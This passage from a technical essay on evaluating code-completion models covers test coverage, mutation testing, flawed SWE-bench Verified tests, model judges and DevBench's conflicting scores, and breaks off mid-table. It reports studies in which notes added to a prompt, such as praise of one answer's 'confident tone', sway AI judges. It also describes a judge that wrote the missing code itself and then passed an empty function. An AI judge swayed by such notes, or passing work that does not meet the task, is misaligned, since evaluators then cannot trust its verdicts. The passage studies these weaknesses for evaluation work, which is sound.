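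Yang and colleagues report no score for empty completions, which would have shown how often the tests pass without the missing code. A better check is to fill each gap with code that parses but crashes when run, such as a reference to an undefined variable. If the tests still pass, they never run the gap. This takes only one test run per gap, and researchers can drop the untested gaps before evaluating any model.

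### Coverage

A coverage tool records which lines of code run during tests. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2024) used this method to choose the gaps in *RepoMasterEval*. Their benchmark has 288 gaps, 115 in Python and 173 in TypeScript, from six repositories started after March 2023. In one file, the tests ran 28 of 59 statements, including both lines in the body of the function `get_dependencies_in_code`, so this function could become a gap.

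This matters because researchers usually count a completion as correct if substituting it for the original code makes no test fail, as in *Repoformer* (Wu, Ahmad and colleagues, 2024).

Coverage measures only whether a line ran, not whether a test checked its result. Suppose the only test of `positives` checks that `positives([3, -2])` returns `[3]`. The test runs the whole function, so coverage is 100%, but the `>= 0` version passes too.

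### Mutation testing

Mutation testing measures how well tests detect mistakes. A program makes many copies of the working code, called mutants, each with one small change, such as a different comparison operator or a deleted statement. A mutant is "killed" if at least one test fails on it, and the mutation score is the share of mutants killed.

Here are three mutants of `positives`, where the original condition is `x > 0`:

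| Changed condition | Test A: `positives([3, -2])` should be `[3]` | Test B: `positives([1, 0])` should be `[1]` |
|---|---|---|
| `x < 0` | fails | fails |
| `x >= 0` | passes | fails |
| `x > 1` | passes | fails |

Test A kills one mutant of three and test B kills all three, though both tests run every line of the function.

Wu and colleagues began with 1,105 existing tests, which killed 73.6% of the Python mutants and 58% of the TypeScript ones. They showed the surviving mutants to a language model, asked it for tests that would catch them, and repaired the tests that did not compile. Adding the 186 new tests raised the percentages of mutants killed to 84.5% and 68.2%. Coverage rose only from 71% to 72% in Python and did not change in TypeScript, so coverage alone would not have shown that the tests had improved.

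All ten models in the study scored 1.9 to 6.9 percentage points lower with the new tests. Changed comparisons and deleted statements had the largest influence, because the original tests often skipped boundary cases and changes to shared data. As with HumanEval+, the stricter tests lowered scores but barely changed the ranking. No model overtook another in either language, although two became tied in Python.

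The plan was to add tests until they killed every mutant, but the final scores for the six projects range from 61.9% to 97.7%. Some of the surviving mutants may be harmless, because changing a program's text doesn't always change what it does. For example, if `positives` receives only whole numbers, `x >= 1` is equivalent to `x > 0`, and no test can distinguish them. Someone has to inspect the surviving mutants to know whether a score below 100% means that the tests are weak.

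Mutation testing also works better in some languages than in others. *XREPOTEST* (2026), a study of tests written by 14 language models, reports that Ruby's mutation tool has trouble with code that decides at run time which method to call, so it produces fewer usable mutants. The main difficulty was getting the tests to run, and those that ran were fairly good at killing mutants.

Researchers also can't simply have a coding agent write the missing tests. In the 2026 benchmark *TestSuiteBench*, agents struggled to write strong test suites from program specifications. The benchmark uses mutants, which are versions of a program that each break a particular rule in its specification and are meant to fail exactly one of the reference tests.

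### What the stronger tests showed about completions

Most of the gaps in RepoMasterEval are blocks of code, and exact match is a poor measure for those. DeepSeek-Coder-33B passed the tests on 44.9% of the Python gaps and matched the reference on about 17%. In TypeScript it passed on 34.6% and matched on about 8%. Exact match therefore rejected around 62% of its passing completions in Python and 77% in TypeScript, larger shares than in any row of the InCoder table.

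A model can fail the tests even when it is able to write the code. GPT-4 passed on only 5.2% of the TypeScript gaps and 20% of the Python ones, far below its results on HumanEval. It often added explanations or repeated the file from its first line, which caused syntax errors. The instruction-tuned version of DeepSeek-Coder also did worse than the base version, and in one example it wrote the right method and then continued with several others. These failures would matter to a developer whose editor inserted the output unchanged, but a tool could trim some of the excess.

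The researchers work at ByteDance and also ran RepoMasterEval on successive versions of their own completion model. Over six months, the model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the acceptance rate, the share of displayed completions that developers accepted. Each version was in use for about a month, so the correlation is based on very few versions. HumanEval scores predicted acceptance poorly. Two versions scored lower than the first on HumanEval but higher on RepoMasterEval, and developers accepted their suggestions more often.

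### Tests that reject working code

Tests can also be too strict when they depend on details of the reference solution that a correct answer doesn't need. The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems that users reported in open-source Python projects. A model receives the report and the code, and must fix the problem without seeing the tests. Some of the tests fail on the original code and must pass after the fix, so an empty answer can't succeed. Others pass before the fix and must still pass after it.

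OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the problems. The company chose those that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4%:

| Flaw | Share of the 138 problems | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require a particular implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
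| Tests check behaviour that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |

The audit deliberately selected hard problems, so its 59.4% error rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed problems are 16% of the 500, and the true share could be higher because the audit didn't examine the other 362.

In one case, users wanted a diagram tool to read Python's type hints. The programmer who fixed it added a function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name. The name isn't in the report, so a correct fix that calls the function something else fails before any test has checked its behaviour. In another case, the original change fixed three problems with a mathematical function, but the description covers only one. Models often fixed that one and failed the tests for the other two.

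Like exact match, such tests reward a model for memorizing the original code. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these require a parameter, `edit_only`, that the problem description doesn't clearly specify. The model's written reasoning shows that it had learned about the parameter from the release notes for Django, the web framework involved.

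This problem probably affects gaps in existing code less, because the code around a gap often shows which names to use, but it can still occur. RepoMasterEval removes the function's name along with its body in function-level gaps, so its researchers had to confirm that the suffix and the retrieved code gave the model enough hints to recover the name. One of their tests also replaces the project's database with a stand-in that records calls, then checks that the completion called `push_object` exactly once. A completion that stored the same data through a different method would fail.

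Screening for these flaws takes a lot of work and still misses some. SWE-bench Verified came from an earlier screening in which three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems. OpenAI already warned when it introduced the benchmark that overly specific tests could reject correct solutions.

*SWE-ABS* (2026) tries to automate part of the repair. It starts from a variant of the reference fix that should behave the same but fails the tests. A coding agent first checks whether the variant is equivalent, then rewrites the tests until both versions pass. If the agent wrongly judges the variant equivalent, the rewritten tests can accept a bug.

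### Why many benchmarks do not run the code

Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *M2RC-Eval*, scored completions in 18 programming languages, with 500 gaps per language, by exact match and edit similarity. They acknowledge that these scores may not reflect performance well. They suggest several reasons why benchmarks of this kind don't run code:

- It is hard to write thorough tests for every place where a gap might be, and a single completed line often doesn't form a function that can run.
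- Each repository needs its own environment, with the right packages and sometimes particular hardware.
- Existing benchmarks with tests mostly cover simpler tasks, such as writing one function body.

The point about single lines is weak, since an evaluator can put the line back into the program and run it, as InCoder and ExecRepoBench do. The lack of coverage is an obstacle, because a line that no test runs can't be scored this way. Setting up the environments probably takes the most work. The gaps in M2RC-Eval's test set come from 5,993 repositories, and at one hour each, setting them up would take one person about three years of full-time work.

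The effort of running tests affected the choice of projects in RepoEval, which has tests only for its function bodies. Zhang and colleagues took these from six repositories, each with 14 to 66 Python files, that they chose because they were small and easy to set up. The lines and function calls come from eight other repositories with 157 to 443 files each. A model's pass rate and its exact match on RepoEval therefore measure different kinds of completion in different projects. The tested functions are also unevenly distributed, with one repository supplying 146 of the 373.

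Alizadeh, Saurabh and Castor (2026) still divided the work this way in *Green AI*, which measured the accuracy and energy use of 25 models on two benchmarks. For McEval, whose tasks are small and self-contained, they ran the tests in a container that the benchmark's developers supply with everything installed. For RepoBench, which uses real repositories, they used exact match and edit similarity. Running that code would have meant resolving each project's dependencies and building complete systems, which they say would have limited the scale of the study and made it harder to reproduce.

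They also argue that a model that sees a lot of the project's code should be able to follow the project's naming. This is reasonable for names, but a model can't determine from a project's conventions whether the programmer chose a loop or a list comprehension.

The time needed to run the tests is a smaller problem than setting up the projects. If every test run in ExecRepoBench took the full two minutes, testing one model on a single machine would take about 39 hours and testing all 33 would take about 53 days, but the work can be split across several machines.

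Language models can now do some of the setup too. In Codev-Bench, a model reads each project's instructions, writes the installation commands, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. Pan and colleagues still selected projects that needed little configuration. Benchmarks that run code will tend to underrepresent large systems as long as those systems remain harder to install.

### Checking only that the program runs

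A simpler option is to run the completed file without testing what it does. *Delulu* (Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues, 2026) uses this to look for methods, parameters, variables or imported modules that don't exist. The benchmark has 1,951 items in seven languages. Each item pairs the original completion with a version in which a language model has replaced one name with a plausible one that doesn't exist, such as a method the library doesn't have.

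The researchers kept an item only if the original file compiled and ran, and the altered file produced the expected error. This avoids the main weakness of ExecRepoBench, because every gap has at least one wrong completion known to fail.

Even this limited check was demanding. Only about 5% of the collected files could work without the rest of their project. About 40% of the items from those files behaved as expected on the first attempt, and about 75% did after a language model repaired the environments by installing missing packages and changing build settings. If those proportions applied evenly, fewer than 4 in 100 collected files would have produced a usable item.

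The strongest of 11 open models, with 32 billion parameters, passed 84.5%. That figure is weak evidence that the completions did what the programmer wanted, because Erfanian and colleagues deliberately left out errors of logic, which would require project-specific tests or someone's judgement to find. Both the `>= 0` version of `positives` and `return []` would pass this check.

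## Language models judging whether code is correct

A model judge could look for the logic errors that Delulu leaves out. It needs neither an installed project nor a recorded answer, so in principle it could score any completion. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) measured how often such verdicts are right in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*. They had eight language models judge 1,405 Java methods and 1,281 Python functions, then compared the verdicts with test results.

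### From prompt to verdict

In *From Code to Courtroom*, He, Shi and colleagues (2025) reviewed 42 studies of model judges in software engineering, 27 of which judged generated code. The judges score one candidate at a time, compare two, or rank a longer list. For a single candidate, the process usually goes like this:

1. A program fills in a prompt template with the task description and the candidate code. It may add surrounding code or a reference solution.
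2. The prompt states a rubric, which defines what to judge and what each score means.
3. The model may write out its reasoning before it commits to a verdict.
4. A second program extracts the verdict from the model's text.

In one of their four prompts, Crupi and colleagues gave the models a description of the function, its first line and the candidate code, and asked for a 0 or a 1 with a reason. They left out the reference solution because a developer who wants new code checked doesn't have one. The models answered in so many formats that two researchers checked every extracted verdict by hand. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B gave no usable verdict on 22% of the Python functions.

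An early design is ICE-Score, by Zhuo (2023). Its prompt tells the model to identify what the problem requires, compare the code with those requirements and give a score from 0 to 4 for either usefulness or correctness. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.59 with the CoNaLa graders from *Out of the BLEU*, compared with 0.56 for CodeBERTScore and 0.52 for chrF by Zhuo's calculation. Its average correlation with HumanEval test results in four languages was 0.34, compared with 0.30 for the best similarity metrics, though METEOR did slightly better in Python. *An LLM-as-Judge Metric for Bridging the Gap with Human Evaluation* (2025) describes a successor, SWE-Judge, which combines several ways of assessing the code instead of asking for a score directly.

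Tong and Zhang (2024), in *CodeJudge*, use two prompts. The first asks the judge to analyze whether the code does everything the task requires. The second contains only that analysis and asks whether it found the code correct, so the answer is a plain "Yes" or "No" that a program can read. The first prompt also forbids the judge to write a corrected version, because doing so can lead it to accept incomplete code. In one of their experiments, a judge told to think step by step received a function with an empty body, wrote the missing code itself, and concluded that "this code snippet" met the requirements.

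Their other design gives partial credit. The judge lists the errors it finds, using a catalogue that assigns each kind a severity, and a program calculates the score:

score = max(0, 1 − (5 × small + 50 × major + 100 × fatal) ÷ 100)

The catalogue rates an unhandled edge case as small, a logic error as major, and an undefined name as fatal. The `>= 0` bug in `positives` could reasonably count as either an edge case or a logic error. The completion scores 0.95, about the same as its edit similarity, if the judge calls the bug an edge case, and 0.50 if the judge calls it a logic error. The catalogue also treats a missing import as negligible, so code that crashes on its first substantive line can get full marks.

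### The `filter` version and the pull of the reference

A judge can credit the `filter` version of `positives` because the prompt doesn't require it to look like the original. The description asks for the positive numbers in `xs`, and the function returns them, using `filter` to keep the items for which `x > 0` is true and `list` to turn the result into a list. By the same reasoning, a judge can reject a version that uses `>= 0`, since zero isn't positive.

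Adding the reference to the prompt can undo some of this. Tong and Zhang scored several solutions to a task that asks for the letters of each word in alphabetical order. The reference is a single expression, and one faulty version matches it except that it omits a call to `join` and crashes on every input.

| Solution | Works? | BLEU | ICE-Score, no reference | ICE-Score, with reference | CodeJudge, partial credit |
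|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference with a variable renamed | yes | 0.86 | 3.5 | 4 | 1 |
| Written as a loop | yes | 0.23 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| One `join` missing | no | 0.78 | 2 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Empty body | no | 0.01 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Without the reference, ICE-Score scored the working loop higher than the faulty version. Adding the reference raised the faulty version's score by one point, so the two tied, but it also helped ICE-Score identify the empty function as useless. CodeJudge gave the same scores with or without the reference.

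This is one example, and the averages are mixed. The table below gives CodeJudge's rank correlations with GPT-3.5 as the judge. APPS contains programming-contest problems, and BigCodeBench contains practical tasks that use many libraries.

| Dataset | Compared with | With reference | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval in five languages | tests | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| APPS | tests | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| BigCodeBench | tests | 0.39 | 0.32 |
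| CoNaLa | human grades | 0.48 | 0.56 |

Including the reference helped on all three datasets with tests but hurt on CoNaLa, where it also hurt the three other judge models that Tong and Zhang tried. They suggest that the judge gives too much weight to differences from the reference. Another possible reason is that CoNaLa's references aren't very good. Zhuo reports that human graders gave them an average of only 3.4 out of 4, and found that including the references made almost no difference to ICE-Score.

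Leaving out the reference has a drawback for code completion that these studies don't measure, because all their tasks come with a description and a gap in a file often doesn't. If `positives` had no description and a vaguer name, the judge couldn't tell whether zero belongs in the result, and the reference might be the only evidence of what the programmer wanted.

### Wrong code accepted, right code rejected

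Crupi and colleagues took their tasks from CoderEval, a benchmark of Java and Python functions with descriptions, human solutions and tests. They dropped 59 of the 460 problems because the human solution failed the tests, and another 27 because a function could pass while doing nothing or only returning a default value such as `null`. This left 374 problems.

Each of the eight models judged the 374 human solutions and all 2,312 functions the models had written, including its own. Two of the models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo, came from OpenAI, and the other six were open models with 1.3 to 34 billion parameters. Across four different prompts, the eight models gave 80,556 verdicts.

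To measure agreement with the tests, the researchers used Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for a judge that does no better than chance. GPT-4-turbo was the best judge overall. These are its results with the prompt that suited it best, which asks for step-by-step reasoning:

| | Java | Python |
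|---|---|---|
| Passing functions it accepted | 72% | 46% |
| Failing functions it accepted | 50% | 35% |
| Kappa | 0.21 | 0.10 |

It accepted half of the wrong Java functions and rejected more than half of the correct Python ones. The smallest models had a kappa of about zero. Changing the prompt made little difference. CodeJudge's two-step prompt gave GPT-4-turbo a kappa of 0.15 on Java and 0.11 on Python.

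These error rates would badly distort a benchmark. If a share p of a model's Java functions is correct, GPT-4-turbo would accept:

judged pass rate = 0.72 × p + 0.50 × (1 − p)

A model that writes a correct function 30% of the time would score 56.6%, and one that does so 50% of the time would score 61.0%, so a 20-point lead shrinks to 4.4 points. A model that never writes a correct function would still score 50%. Exact match also shrinks differences, but it gives no credit to incorrect functions if the reference is correct.

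The researchers read 15 false acceptances and 15 false rejections from each judge. The most common reason for accepting wrong code was missing the bug (37%), followed by lacking context about other code the function needed to use (32%) and unclear descriptions (27%). When judges rejected correct code, they most often criticised statements that weren't there or reported that something was missing when it was present (33%). Missing context can't be the main problem, because the results were much the same on the 138 problems that depend only on the standard library.

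### Verdicts on their own code

A judge that favours its own completions would compare models unfairly. Crupi and colleagues found that when GPT-4-turbo judged its own Java functions, the share it accepted was 41 percentage points higher than the share that passed the tests. For the other seven models' code, the gap was between 19 and 35 points. GPT-4-turbo's preference for its own code was statistically significant, but negligible by the study's measure of effect size, and the other judges showed no such preference.

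GPT-4-turbo rejected 47% of the human solutions, which gave it a figure of −0.47 for human code. Every other judge's figure was negative too. The researchers had kept only human solutions that pass the tests, so the figure could never be above zero. They read the negative figures as a bias against human code, perhaps because it looks less natural to a language model, but the figures alone don't show this.

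That is still well above the 28% of all passing Java functions that it rejected, so it must have been more lenient towards correct code from models. The difference may come from style or from the difficulty of the problems. The human solutions cover every problem, including those no model solved, and code for a hard problem is probably harder to judge.

The researchers also tested whether correct verdicts reflected any understanding of the code. They took 332 correct functions that both OpenAI models had accepted and made two versions of each, one with a small bug inserted automatically and one rewritten without changing its behaviour, for example by replacing a `for` loop with a `while` loop. Both models rejected at least 88% of the buggy versions, but GPT-4-turbo also rejected 21% of the harmless Java rewrites and 36% of the Python ones. Some of these reversals may be ordinary variation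 between runs. Still, a judge that changes its verdict when only the form of the code changes has some of the weakness that makes string matching unreliable.

### Newer judges on pairs of answers

GPT-4-turbo dates from 2023, and later judges are much better. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared 26 of them on 5,352 pairs of answers to programming-contest problems. In each pair, only one answer passes the tests, and the judge has to choose it, so guessing gives 50%. Most of the judges first wrote their own solution and compared both answers with it. The researchers showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results.

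There are three kinds of task: writing a program, repairing one that failed, and predicting the right output for a test. These are some of the accuracies:

| Judge | Writing % | Repair % | Tests % | Average % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82 | 85 | 79 | 82 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 79 | 83 | 77 | 80 |
| QwQ-32B | 77 | 78 | 74 | 76 |
| Qwen3-8B | 71 | 72 | 54 | 66 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58 | 66 | 53 | 59 |
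| Self-Taught-70B | 57 | 60 | 52 | 56 |

The first four were trained to reason at length before answering. Self-Taught-70B was trained specifically as a judge, but Qwen3-8B beat it with about a ninth of the parameters.

The two studies' figures can be put on roughly the same scale. If a judge scores two answers separately and picks at random when it gives both the same verdict, its accuracy on pairs is:

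(1 + share of right code accepted − share of wrong code accepted) ÷ 2

This gives GPT-4-turbo 61% on Java and about 56% on Python, close to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 59%. The tasks differ, so the comparison is loose, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's 82% is clearly a large improvement. That result is more than a year old, so the best current judges may well do better.

Choosing between a right and a wrong answer is easier than deciding whether a single completion works, because one of the two is guaranteed to be correct. In practice, both may be wrong. When Jiang and colleagues had ten of the judges score each answer separately from 1 to 5, between 37% and 60% of the pairs were tied. QwQ-32B scored the correct answer higher in 46% of pairs and the wrong one higher in 7%, with ties in the other 47%. Even counting half of the ties as correct, its accuracy was 69%, compared with 77% when it was given both answers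 together. But comparisons don't measure what share of a model's completions works.

Accuracy also depended on which model wrote the code. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly in 90% of the pairs written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only 73% of its own. Jiang and colleagues suspect that coding style or formatting influences the judges. The selection of problems could also explain the difference, because the benchmark includes a problem only if the model that wrote the code got it right on some attempts and wrong on others, so a stronger model's pairs will come from harder problems. Either way, a judge that makes more mistakes on one model's code than on another's can rank the models in the wrong order.

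Accuracy also changed by up to 14 points depending on whether the correct answer came first or second. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to choose the second answer, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had the smallest position bias. Averaging the results from both orders keeps this bias from favouring either answer, but readers who see only the average can't detect the bias.

### Remarks that change the verdict

Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, used the CodeJudgeBench pairs to test how easily a judge can be swayed. They left the code unchanged and added a note to the prompt that praised or described the first answer, for example calling it "a refined revision" and the second an "unrefined draft". Other notes mentioned a confident tone, more detail, a famous model as the source, or the approval of 90% of developers. Including answer order, they studied twelve such influences.

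The judges were two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, and an OpenAI model that the paper calls only "GPT". These are some of the accuracies on the program-writing task:

| Note about the first answer | Qwen3-4B, right answer first % | Right answer second % | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, right answer first % | Right answer second % | GPT, right answer first % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5 | 75.4 | 61.0 | 44.3 | 80.0 |
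| Refined revision | 76.7 | 65.5 | 86.9 | 16.8 | 89.2 |
| Confident tone | 76.4 | 66.9 | 92.6 | 8.4 | 88.9 |
| More detailed | 57.6 | 80.2 | 30.4 | 72.1 | 70.0 |

The note about a confident tone made Qwen2.5-Coder-3B choose the first answer almost every time, whether or not that answer was correct. Its average accuracy over both answer orders fell only slightly, from 52.6% without a note to 50.5% with it. This judge was close to guessing even without the note, so the note determined most of its verdicts. Qwen3-4B was more accurate, and the notes affected it less.

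GPT's apparent improvement from 80.0% to 89.2% needs the same caution. To limit costs, Zhao and colleagues tested it only with the right answer first, so a stronger preference for the first answer would raise its score just as better judgement would. GPT's drop to 70.0% shows that notes can sway it too. On the test-prediction task, a remark about "rich formatting and engaging trivia" lowered its accuracy from 77.5% to 61.0%.

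An evaluator wouldn't normally add such notes on purpose. But a prompt may name the model that wrote each answer, and models often praise their own code in the accompanying explanation. Removing that text makes judges slightly less accurate. In CodeJudgeBench, they averaged 71.4% with the complete response, 70.3% with only the code and 69.3% with the comments removed as well. A completion tool usually inserts code without an explanation, so this is less of a problem for completions.

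The judges often changed their answers when asked the same question again. On the program-writing task without any note, GPT gave the same answer in two identical runs 85% of the time. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B did so 59% of the time, not far above the 50% expected by chance. Adding the confident-tone note raised Qwen's agreement to 86% without making its verdicts more accurate, so agreement between runs is poor evidence that a judge is right.

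Qwen3-4B gave an answer in the required form in only 44% of cases across the three tasks. It often kept writing until it ran out of space, or started to solve the problem itself. The accuracies above exclude cases without a valid answer, so Qwen3-4B's figures cover less than half of the pairs.

### Judging compared with testing

A judge mainly saves set-up work, since it needs no tests, installed projects or sandbox, but it can still take a long time to run. Tong and Zhang measured 1 to 19 seconds per verdict, depending on the model and the design. GPT-3.5 took 2.7 seconds for the two-step version without a reference. At that speed, judging the 2.4 million completions in the chunking study one after another would take about 75 days. Testing them at ten seconds each would take nine months, and exact match would take almost no time. Judges that reason at length take longer, and comparing pairs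 in both orders doubles the number of calls.

Model judges also make different errors from tests. Coverage and mutation tools can show where tests are likely to miss bugs, and a test normally gives the same result every time, whoever wrote the code. A judge may be wrong about any line, and its verdict can change with the wording of the prompt or the order of the answers, or from one run to the next. Nothing in the verdict reveals the mistake, so measuring a judge's reliability requires tests or people.

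One practical approach is to run tests on a sample of completions, measure how often the judge accepts right and wrong code there, and correct its score on the rest:

estimated pass rate = (judged pass rate − share of wrong code accepted) ÷ (share of right code accepted − share of wrong code accepted)

With GPT-4-turbo's Java figures, the divisor is only 0.22, so an error of one point in the judged rate becomes an error of about 4.5 points in the estimate. A better judge has a larger divisor and needs less correction. The evaluator also has to measure the judge's error rates separately for each model being compared, because judges make more mistakes on some models' code than on others'.

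A judge is most useful where the tests fall short. In the bank-account example from ExecRepoBench, it might notice that a completion never calls `A.sync()`, even if no test checks the database. It can also accept a correct fix that fails only because the tests expect a function with a particular name. In some of the "false rejections" that Crupi and colleagues read, the judge was right and the tests had passed a faulty function. A judge can also assess qualities that tests don't measure, such as how much work a failed completion would save, though developers may not agree with its assessments.

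Even a weak judge can help decide which completions a person should read among those that pass the tests. Suppose 14 of 100 passing completions are wrong, about the share that HumanEval+ found for GPT-4. A judge with GPT-4-turbo's Java error rates would reject 7 of those 14 and 24 of the 86 correct ones. A reviewer could read those 31 completions instead of all 100 and find half of the bugs. The reviewer would probably find fewer in practice, because bugs that the tests miss are likely to be subtle enough for the judge to miss too.

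Zhao and colleagues similarly recommend that evaluators compile the code, run tests or ask a person if a judge changes its choice when the question is repeated or the answers are swapped. They also recommend that the person look at the code before seeing the judge's verdict.

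## DevBench: tests, similarity and a model judge on the same completions

Scores from different studies are hard to compare because the studies use different tasks and models. *DevBench*, a benchmark from Microsoft and Caltech, applies tests, text similarity and a model judge to the same completions. The completions come from nine models on 1,800 tasks in Python, JavaScript, TypeScript, Java, C++ and C#. The model that did best on the tests got a mediocre score from the judge.

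### Synthetic tasks based on real use

The researchers started from Microsoft's records of more than a billion code completions, which include the surrounding code and whether the developer accepted, rejected or edited the suggestion. They examined samples to find common situations in which completion tools fail, and sorted these into six categories:

- using a library correctly
- following the purpose of existing code
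- translating between code and comments
- working from very little context
- continuing a pattern
- completing complicated syntax

DevBench uses newly written tasks rather than the developers' own code, to protect their privacy. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 each wrote 19 tasks for every combination of language and category, 2,052 in total. The researchers dropped 89 that failed automatic checks, 41 that closely resembled tasks in public benchmarks, and 122 that human reviewers rejected.

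A model receives the prefix, a marker where the code should go, and the suffix if there is one. A script then inserts the completion, adds hidden assertions and runs the program. Each task is a small, self-contained program, so this takes about 15 minutes per model on a laptop and doesn't require setting up a real repository.

The tasks are deliberately hard. The printed instructions for writing them require the missing code to depend on at least two details of the surrounding code, and an assertion to test an edge case that the comments don't mention. About 60% of the reviewers' rejections were for tasks that were too simple. The categories come from real use, but a pass rate on DevBench doesn't estimate how often the suggestions a developer receives will work.

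### The three scores

The test score is pass@1, here the average share of a model's five samples per task that pass every assertion.

The main similarity score compares how often each token occurs in the completion and in the reference, using cosine similarity:

cosine similarity = Σ aᵢbᵢ ÷ √(Σ aᵢ² × Σ bᵢ²)

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the number of times token i occurs in the two texts. This measure ignores token order, so `a - b` and `b - a` score 1 against each other, although the paper calls it a measure of semantic similarity. If every symbol in `positives` counts as a token, the buggy `>= 0` version scores 0.94 and the correct `filter` version scores 0.51. The researchers also report how often the first line matches the reference exactly.

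The judge is Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model. It gives up to five points for relevance to the context and five for helpfulness.

### Three different rankings

GPT-5.5 had the highest pass rate, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was almost level with it and had the highest similarity. The judge's scores don't follow the pass rates:

| Model | Pass % | Judge's score (0–10) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 43.5 | 6.11 |
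| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 32.1 | 9.22 |

The rank correlation between two of these scores depends on d, the difference between a model's positions in the two rankings. For nine models without ties:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × Σd² ÷ (9 × 80)

From the published results, the correlation is about 0.75 between tests and similarity, 0.45 between tests and the judge, and 0.75 between similarity and the judge. The judge's ranking is therefore closer to the similarity ranking than to the test ranking. But with only nine models, two unrelated rankings would have a correlation of at least 0.45, positive or negative, more than one time in five, so these figures don't show that the judge's ranking is related to the test ranking.

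An earlier version of the paper used different tasks and older models. Its results show why a fairly high correlation between tests and similarity can mislead. The similarity columns are averages over the six languages:

| Model | Pass % | Cosine similarity | First line matches % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 84.8 | 0.65 | 51.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80.6 | 0.63 | 49.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 79.7 | 0.64 | 49.9 |
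| GPT-4.1 | 78.7 | 0.64 | 49.3 |
| GPT-4o | 77.2 | 0.64 | 50.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75.3 | 0.67 | 51.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 72.0 | 0.64 | 52.2 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 66.4 | 0.56 | 38.5 |
| Ministral 3B | 48.6 | 0.47 | 28.3 |

Pass rate and cosine similarity have a rank correlation of about 0.54 across all nine models. Without the two weakest models, that correlation is about zero, and the correlation between pass rate and first-line matches is −0.54. Similarity separated the two weakest models from the rest but did not distinguish among the other seven, which are the ones most people would want help choosing between.

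The judge in that version, OpenAI's o3-mini, ranked GPT-4o first, although GPT-4o came fifth on the tests. Claude 4 Sonnet, which did best on the tests, ranked lower. The two versions used different judges, tasks and models, but in both, the judge did not rank the best model on the tests first.

The best pass rate fell from 84.8% to 43.5% after the researchers rewrote the tasks and moved all the assertions into a hidden field, so the fall doesn't mean that models got worse. In the earlier version, the assertions for Java, C++ and C# were in the suffix, where the model could read them. All nine models had a higher pass rate in each of those languages than in any of the other three. The tasks in those languages may also have been easier, but the similarity scores give little sign of it. Claude 4 Sonnet passed 88.9% in C# and 74.5% in Python, while its similarity was slightly lower in C#.

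### Missing C# completions

Mistral Medium 3.5's C# completions have a cosine similarity of 0.00 and pass none of the tests, yet their judge score is 9.26. Other models also have near-zero similarity in C#. The paper says one of these results reflects a real gap in that model's command of C#, but it doesn't explain Mistral's.

A real gap in quality is very unlikely to produce a similarity of 0.00 averaged over 1,500 completions (300 tasks per language, five samples per task). Even bad code would normally share something with the reference, and the same reasoning applies to Granite-Coder-8B's zero on ExecRepoBench. Ministral 3B, a much smaller model from the same company, scored 0.49 in C# in the earlier version and had a pass rate of 53.1%.

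Output format can't explain all of it either. Explanations or formatting marks around the code could make every test fail, but the code would still share tokens with the reference.

A refusal or an empty answer would explain Mistral's zeros for similarity and tests in C#, but not its judge score. The judge should score an empty completion very low, yet it gave Mistral 9.26 in C#, close to the model's average of about 9.21 in the other languages.

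The best explanation is that the judge scored real completions that the other two scripts never received. For example, a program that extracts the code from each answer could have failed on Mistral's C# answers and saved empty text, while the judge may have received the answers before that step. *DevBench*'s public repository contains the completions and the judge's scores, so readers can check for empty C# entries.

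Such a fault would affect the rankings. Without C#, Mistral's overall pass rate rises from 32.1% to 38.5%. GPT-5.5 also loses its lead, with a pass rate of 45.4% in the other five languages against 46.7% for Claude Opus 4.7. That difference is small enough to be chance, but GPT-5.5's first place depends on the one language with suspect data. Lost completions would also make tests and similarity seem to agree more than they do, because each lost completion lowers both scores for the same model.

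### How the researchers checked the judge

The researchers adjusted the judge's prompt using 10,000 real completions, choosing the criteria that best separated suggestions developers had accepted unchanged, edited or rejected. Three experienced annotators then scored another 450 completions from 0 to 10. The judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the annotators' average, with large disagreements on about 50 completions (11%).

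A correlation of 0.81 is high, but the choice of sample probably raised it. The researchers chose completions from across the range of scores, and it is easier to agree on an order when some completions are very good and others very bad. Correlation also doesn't measure how generous a judge is. A judge that added two points to every human score would have a perfect correlation. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 judges and found 36 whose correlation with people was at least 0.80. Only 27 of those also passed a stricter test of whether they agreed with people as well as people agree with each other.

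More importantly, the validation shows that the judge predicts these annotators' scores fairly well, but it doesn't measure how well the judge detects code that fails. The scores are not test results, and people can overlook the same bugs as the judge.

### Why good agreement on single items can give a different ranking

A judge can treat every model alike and still disagree with the tests about which is better. Suppose a completion can be correct, nearly right or useless, and the judge gives these 9.5, 9 and 1 points on average. Here are two invented models:

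| | Correct | Nearly right | Useless | Average judge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
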